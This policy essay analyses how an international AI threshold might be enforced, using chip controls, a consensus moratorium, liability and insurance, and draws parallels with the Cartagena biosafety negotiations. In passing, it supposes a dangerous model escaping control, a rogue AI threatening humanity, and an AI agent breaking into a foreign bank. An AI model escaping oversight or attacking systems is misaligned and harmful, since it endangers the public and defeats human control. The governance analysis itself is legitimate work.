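In 1993 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, adopted the idea that regulators could judge a genetically modified food by comparing it with the unmodified version. Gupta describes the long argument that followed over which tests could show that two foods were equivalent, and concludes that appealing to "sound science" cannot settle whose science to use. Governments that agreed on an AI threshold could likewise keep arguing about whether a particular model had reached it.

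Because few companies make advanced AI chips, limits on AI would be easier to enforce if those companies' governments cooperated. Llerena (2023), in *Global Governance of High-Risk Artificial Intelligence*, notes that one Taiwanese company, TSMC, dominated the manufacture of these chips, which training requires in large numbers. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) proposes building tamper-resistant controls into chips so that inspectors could check how people used them in any country. According to the paper, persuading governments and manufacturers to adopt the chips is a bigger obstacle than the engineering. The biosafety treaties have no similar point of control, because farmers can multiply seed without a specialised factory.

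Proposals written for AI are closer to what a halt would need. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that sets a computing-power threshold above which developers would face oversight and audits. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without catastrophic risk. A COP recommendation would provide neither inspections nor penalties, but it could still strengthen the position of company employees or officials who already wanted to stop.

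A moratorium would not affect models that people had already downloaded. Someone might also improve an existing model until it crossed the threshold, using far less computing power than the original training required.

#### Liability

Under a liability rule, the company may cross the threshold but must pay for the damage. That gives it a reason to be careful, especially about frequent harms that investigators can trace. For example, if one of its agents breaks into a foreign bank, investigators may be able to use the company's records to identify the user and see what the agent did.

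The victim still has to establish who is responsible and collect the money. AEI, an American policy institute generally opposed to heavy regulation, described European plans in 2024 that would have made this easier. Operators of high-risk AI systems would have been strictly liable, and other operators would have been presumed at fault unless they proved they had taken due care. Such rules help little if the attacker used a downloaded copy on a private computer, because there may be no records and the attacker may have no money.

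Liability deters companies least from the largest harms, because a company can lose no more than its assets. Suppose a company with assets worth 100 units takes a 1% risk of causing 10,000 units of damage. The expected damage to everyone else is 100, but the company's expected payment is only 1, so it has far too little reason to stop.

Wilson similarly criticizes the Protocol's liability supplement, which had not yet entered into force, because its duty to act before damage occurs may not cover a small chance of an enormous disaster. An AI law could avoid this gap by requiring insurance before training begins. If no insurer would cover the model, the company could not lawfully train it, and liability would then limit development.

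| Event | Import refusal | Moratorium by consensus | Liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company trains past the threshold | Does not stop it | Stops it only if its government agrees and enforces the halt | Does not stop it unless insurance is required first |
| Company sells remote access | Blocks most lawful customers in the refusing country | Leaves no such model to sell if the halt worked | Makes the company pay for harm that victims can trace |
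| People download the model | Cannot recall copies | Can prevent a new release but not recall an old one | Reaches the publisher or user only if the law covers them and they can pay |
| Someone attacks from a third country | Gives almost no protection | Protects only if the halt covered that model | May provide compensation afterwards |

The right to refuse, developing countries' clearest win, would therefore do little to enforce this threshold. Gupta observes that exporters wanted the Protocol to make trade predictable, while importers wanted flexibility in their decisions. A training halt needs every country to make the same decision, so its supporters would be asking developing countries to give up some of that flexibility.

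### The case that more states would tighten thresholds

Most countries have no company that could cross a high AI threshold, so a halt would require nothing of their own developers. They would still be harmed if a dangerous model escaped control, and refusing to import it would not protect them. In this respect, a dangerous model is less like a gene drive than like an autonomous weapon, which most developing countries fear and do not expect to build.

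Llerena also argues that states have common interests because, if a rogue AI threatened all of humanity, it would not matter which state had built it. On this argument, even rivals should want every producer to stop. The presidents of Kenya and South Africa have already signed the appeal for a possible body that would convene states when models cross thresholds.

Wider participation could also leave developers fewer places to escape the limit. Wilson mentions Richard Seed, an American physicist who threatened to clone a human in Mexico or Japan if the United States banned it. An AI company might similarly move its data centres. States are also more likely to join rules they helped write. Villalobos and Maas note that India stayed out of Europe's cybercrime convention, and Brazil stayed out until 2022, partly because neither took part in the negotiations.

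Countries without AI companies still expect benefits from AI. A halt could delay cheaper medical advice or better tools for farmers, and governments may see that delay much as African officials saw a delay to gene drives. The G-77 has asked for technology, finance and freedom to choose national policies, but not for a threshold. Its members might accept a threshold that affected only a few of the largest models and oppose one low enough to cover their own companies.

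Even if most developing countries wanted a strict AI threshold, the producers could refuse it. About 100 countries support binding rules on autonomous weapons, but the Geneva talks have still not settled whether the text will be binding. Adding countries to AI negotiations could make the demands stricter without changing the rules that apply to AI companies.

### The case that more states would loosen them or change nothing

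Under consensus rules, each additional state can block an agreement. *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, a paper from the Washington policy institute CEPA, argues that more participants make a meaningful agreement less likely, and that talks should start with the major powers rather than at the UN. Three or four governments could at least discuss inspections of particular data centres without also negotiating development aid and trade.

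The biosafety record gives this argument some support. Governments reached agreement on the terminator moratorium by making it non-binding, and in 2018 they replaced a proposed halt to gene drive releases with conditions. In AI talks, developing countries would probably insist on access to the technology and on room to develop their own industries. Pakistan has warned that pacing AI could become a form of gatekeeping. Negotiators might answer these concerns by raising the threshold, adding exceptions for national development or making the halt voluntary.

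Many governments also lack the staff to judge whether a proposed threshold is too high, so they might follow their regional bloc or a producer that offered them computing power. A universal agreement could then give political approval to a threshold that the leading companies chose because it would not slow them down.

Supporters of wider participation can reply that small groups have also failed to agree on strict limits. The 28 signatories of the Seoul statement missed their own deadline for defining severe-risk thresholds. At Cartagena, six exporters blocked a text that most other countries would have accepted. If the producers are the main obstacle, excluding the other countries leaves that obstacle in place and removes pressure on the producers to accept limits.

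The decision rule matters as much as the number of members. Producers could agree on a halt among themselves and then invite other states to join without letting them weaken it. Governments could also adopt later changes by a majority that had to include most producers. Both arrangements would avoid giving every new member a veto, though neither would force an unwilling producer to join.

An agreement could also offer countries access to permitted AI in return for accepting limits. In the invented example, guaranteeing that access halved the benefit given up, which made even a partial halt worthwhile. *The Open-Weight Paradox* suggests that development banks could pay for hospitals, schools and farm advisory services to use chips with built-in controls. A government would then gain useful technology by accepting the controls.

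The Convention's parties have made similar exchanges before. In 2010 they adopted a protocol on sharing the benefits of genetic resources, along with a ten-year plan for nature and a decision on funding. In 2022 they agreed to new biodiversity targets in exchange for progress on payments for genetic data. Biosafety was not a major part of the 2022 deal, so governments bargaining over AI could also agree on access and money but leave out the threshold.
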